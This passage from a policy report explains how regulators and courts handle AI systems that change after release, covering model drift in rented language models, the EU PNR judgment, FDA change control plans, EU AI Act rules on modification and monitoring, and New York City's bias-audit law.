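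Other models varied even over short periods. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, so its later fall may not reflect an update. Facchini repeated each test only once, which is not enough to measure how much a model normally varies.

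### Version drift, product drift and notice

Facchini distinguishes two ways a rented model can change. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for instance through new safety filters, default settings or hardware. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it put Fable 5 back into service with a new filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Which kind has occurred cannot be determined from results alone, so Facchini presents version drift only as a possible explanation for the change in GPT-4.1.

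Providers usually announce product drift, but their stated notice periods range from none to six months:

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1, which closes in January 2027) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | – |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only |
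| Google | None for stable models | About 3½ months |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than they promised in their documentation, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or legal reasons. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, but large customers may have negotiated better terms. Even six months' notice is shorter than the year for which New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool.

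Once a provider has removed a model, outside users can no longer run it alongside its successor on new cases. They can still compare the successor's answers with saved answers to the same prompts, which is one reason to keep the exact prompts and every response. Facchini also recommends recording which model answered each request, and treating any notice that a model will be retired or its requests redirected as a reason to repeat the audit.

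Providers rarely date changes to their models, so announcements will not reveal version drift. A customer could look for it by sending the same test cases at regular intervals and using a sequential test to limit false alarms. Each round should include repeated calls to measure how much the answers vary by chance. The model name returned with a response is not enough to detect drift, because Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while its recorded name stayed the same.

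## How courts and regulators treat systems that keep changing

Lawmakers and courts have four main ways to deal with systems that change. They can forbid unreviewed changes, approve planned changes in advance, make the owner monitor the system after release, or require audits at fixed intervals. A company that rents a model may have no right to be told about changes unless a contract or a law requires notice.

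### Forbidding changes that nobody has reviewed

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a special police unit in each member state. The unit compares the data with lists of wanted people. It may also apply "pre-determined criteria", which describe a suspicious pattern, such as a last-minute booking, paid in cash, on a route that drug traffickers often use. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union left the directive in force but interpreted it narrowly.

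In paragraph 194, the judges held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if they come from a self-learning system "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. They based this partly on the requirement that an officer check every match by hand before the unit passes it on. If nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the officer has nothing to check, and the passenger cannot effectively argue in court that the match was discriminatory.

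The Court of Justice requires the police units to review the criteria regularly, adapt them to new circumstances and use their experience to reduce false matches. The units must also document how they process the data, and a judge who hears a complaint must be able to examine the criteria and the programs that apply them.

Lawyers disagree about how much paragraph 194 forbids. On a narrow reading, it forbids only models that alter themselves, so a unit could use a learned model if a person reviewed and approved each version. The words "without human intervention or review" support this reading. On a broad reading, it forbids any learned model whose results nobody can explain. The judges' second argument supports this reading, because a frozen neural network is as opaque as one that keeps learning. The judgment also adds "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the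 two were the same, and the press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), repeats the phrase without explaining it.

Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls the passage ambiguous and takes it to mean that learned models are acceptable only under very strict conditions. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, 2023), also consider the scope of the ban debatable, but find it clear that the judges insist on meaningful human involvement. The narrow reading fits the wording better but doesn't solve the problem of opacity, so a unit that relied on that reading would still have to show that its officers and the courts could understand each match.

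Human review may also be a weaker safeguard than the court assumes. Suppose 100 of 100 million passengers are serious offenders, and the criteria flag 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Officers would have to check about 100,000 matches to find 90 offenders. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officers can give proper attention to thousands of false matches. They also cite research suggesting that reviewers are more likely to accept a program's result when it agrees with their prejudices.

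The ruling interprets one directive, so it does not bind a lender or a benefits agency, but the Dutch benefits model shows what it might mean for them. People chose the indicators, and the agency applied the same scorecard to a whole month's applications, so the model would probably pass the narrow test if someone had reviewed each new scorecard. It would have difficulty passing the broad test because the staff who checked the applications did not know why the model had selected them.

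On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found two laws unconstitutional that allowed the police in Hesse and Hamburg to link and analyse their stored data with software. The laws set too low a threshold for such an intrusion. Under the ruling, the seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the method of analysis. Self-learning systems can make it more serious, since they may develop patterns that officers cannot retrace, and lawmakers can make it less serious by excluding such systems. The police therefore need a stronger justification and better safeguards to use a self-learning system, but the ruling does not forbid it.

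Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, argue that public authorities can lawfully use AI to make decisions. This would require the law to set out in some detail what a system may do, and each decision to come with detailed reasons, especially about the information and data behind it. Regular monitoring would also use those reasons.

### Approving changes in advance

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a change before the manufacturer has made it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. A manufacturer submits a plan together with its application to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts:

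- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the test results that a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

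One example the FDA has used since a 2019 discussion paper is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. In the example, the manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the approved version detects 90% of emergencies and raises 20 false alarms per 100 patient-days. The protocol allows a new version only if it detects at least 90% of emergencies and raises fewer false alarms. A retrained version that detects 91% and raises 14 false alarms can go straight into use. A version that detects only 87% cannot, even if it raises just 8 false alarms. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead, because the plan covered only improvements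 to the existing alarm.

The manufacturer also generally needs a new submission to alter the plan itself, or to make a change outside it that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But the plan may allow software to install updates automatically, as long as they follow the protocol. The FDA therefore accepts changes that no person reviews individually, which the EU court seems to rule out for passenger screening.

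A good protocol would require enough test cases and limit how often the manufacturer can try again. If the manufacturer tests each version on 200 emergencies, a version that really detects only 87% of emergencies still has about a 12% chance of reaching the required 90%. If the manufacturer tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%.

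Approving each device separately can also miss effects on other devices. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre whose members include technology companies, describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them afterwards. The second system uses the risk estimate to set its alarms, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. Some patients may now fall into a different risk class, and the second system may work less well even though it has not changed.

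### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must show through a conformity assessment before release that the system meets the requirements.

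A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, quote in full, a change is substantial if

the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, **and** it affects compliance with the requirements **or** alters the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

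Providers assess most systems for lending, hiring or benefits themselves, without an outside body. A lender that built its own model would therefore write the list of permitted changes and check its own compliance, whereas an FDA reviewer examines a manufacturer's plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A lender that listed "monthly retraining on new loans" without limits could avoid repeat assessments, but an auditor would learn little from the list about what might change.

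Routine updates are hard to classify. In another example from CERRE, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, and adds attendance records and an analysis of video recordings, this is likely to be a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
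- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor provides. The code and the training data stay the same, but different people reach the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly.

Each of these changes could affect compliance, so whether it counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. This also affects who is responsible, because a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

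Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers can predict how training on new data will change a model. With deep learning and many other complex methods, providers generally cannot guarantee, before the new data arrive, how the model will change. A provider could in theory calculate how much a given amount of further training can change a model's behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for doing this and are sceptical that one will appear soon.

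Their objection is weaker if the provider specifies acceptable results in advance instead of trying to predict the change. The lender could promise to release a new version only if its worst-group accuracy stays above one stated level, its statistical parity gap stays below another, and churn does not exceed 3%. This would resemble the FDA's modification protocol, but it would not protect against failures the tests cannot detect, such as wrong refusals if the lender tests each version only on loans it has granted.

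### Feedback loops and monitoring after release

Article 15 of the AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must design it to eliminate the risk of such loops, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any that remain.

It is doubtful that the lender's system "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15, because its developers fit a new model every month and then release it, but the feedback loop is the same. Article 10 partly closes this gap by requiring providers to examine training data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence inputs for future operations. This duty applies whether or not the system learns automatically.

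To check for bias, an auditor often needs data on people's ethnicity or health, which data protection law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which allows companies that use a high-risk system to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already do this. The article does not require companies that use these systems to look for bias.

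Article 72, *Post-market monitoring by providers* (European Union, 2024), requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether the system still complies. This monitoring could detect a slow decline caused by something other than an update, such as a change in the applicants. But providers must still wait for outcomes, and monitoring does not reveal whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. A provider may also depend on its customers for data, since the customers see the decisions.

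The dates have changed since the AI Act was passed. The original date for most high-risk rules was 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the main ones because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
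| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements start for lending, hiring, benefits and similar uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, Articles 10 and 15 therefore do not yet apply. It is less clear whether Article 72 applies, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 72 is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that the monitoring duty has applied to high-risk AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is also postponed, so it is unclear how a regulator could enforce the duty until that article applies.

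The transitional rule also favours models that stay the same. If a private lender puts its system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A substantial modification is partly defined as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, but older systems never had that assessment, so it is hard to tell whether monthly retraining would bring them under the Act. A cautious lender might stop updating its model to avoid the question, even if the model were becoming less accurate.

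### Audits at fixed intervals

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

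impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 deserves a closer look.

An annual figure can hide a recent change. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men all year, but selects 47.5% of women for the first six months and, after an update, 35% for the next six. If equal numbers of women apply in each half, an auditor using the full year's records would find that the tool selected 41.25% of women, which is 0.83 times the rate for men. For the version in use at the time of the audit, the ratio is 0.70. The law does not require a new audit after an update, so that version could stay in use for another year with a published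 ratio of 0.83.

Compliance also appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law.

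The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An audit requirement therefore also needs someone to check which employers use such tools.

### What each technique catches

The four techniques detect different kinds of change. These include slow drift, such as a gradual shift in who applies for loans, sudden updates by the system's owner, and silent changes that an outside provider makes to a rented model without telling the owner.

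| Technique | Slow drift | Sudden update | Silent change by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreviewed change | Missed unless people also review the rule regularly | Caught before release | Forbidden, but the owner may not notice it |
| Plan approved in advance | Caught only if the plan includes monitoring | Caught before release if the tests are good enough | Missed unless the owner controls the version |
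| Monitoring after release | Caught once enough outcomes arrive | Caught after it has affected people | Caught if it visibly alters the results |
| Yearly audit | Caught at the next audit if large enough | Missed for up to a year | Missed for up to a year, and hard to date |

Bans and advance plans work before a change affects anyone, but they depend on someone knowing that the change is coming. Monitoring and audits can detect unannounced changes, though only after the system has made decisions. A lender's supervisor would therefore need at least one technique of each kind.

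Unannounced changes are the hardest to control because the organisation that makes them often does not make the decisions. Article 25(4) of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Regulators could interpret "information" to include notice of every change to a model, but the Act does not spell this out, so a lender that rents a model should require this notice in the contract.

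### Whether to freeze a model

A regulator could avoid many of these difficulties by requiring owners to freeze their models. If a model is frozen, an audit of how it treats a given application stays accurate. Two people who submit identical applications, one in May and the other in June, receive the same answer, and a lawyer who challenges a decision can test the model that made it. A frozen model also cannot learn from records that its own decisions have distorted, or pick up a shortcut from a marketing campaign that begins after its release.

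But freezing a model preserves whatever it has already learned. The lender's frozen model would refuse night-time applicants indefinitely. A frozen model can also become less accurate over time, as the one at the children's hospital in Perth did. A company that rents its model can freeze it only while the provider keeps it available. Gerards writes that a passenger-screening model that cannot adapt soon loses its relevance, but that people can easily lose control of one that updates itself.

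Regulators can require that a model be released as a series of frozen versions, each accepted beforehand by a person or an approved test. This is a compromise between freezing a model permanently and letting it change after every case. American banks already develop their lending models this way. The approach preserves most of the advantages of freezing if the owner keeps the old versions and does not replace them faster than anyone can check them.

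The right interval between versions depends on how quickly the link between features and outcomes changes and how soon the outcomes are known. If the link has clearly changed, as it did after the lender's campaign, waiting for the next scheduled version would lead to more wrong refusals. The lender could suspend the 10% cut-off for night-time applicants with a temporary written rule while it tests a new model. An auditor could read that rule, and the loans it allowed would provide the outcomes missing from the lender's records.
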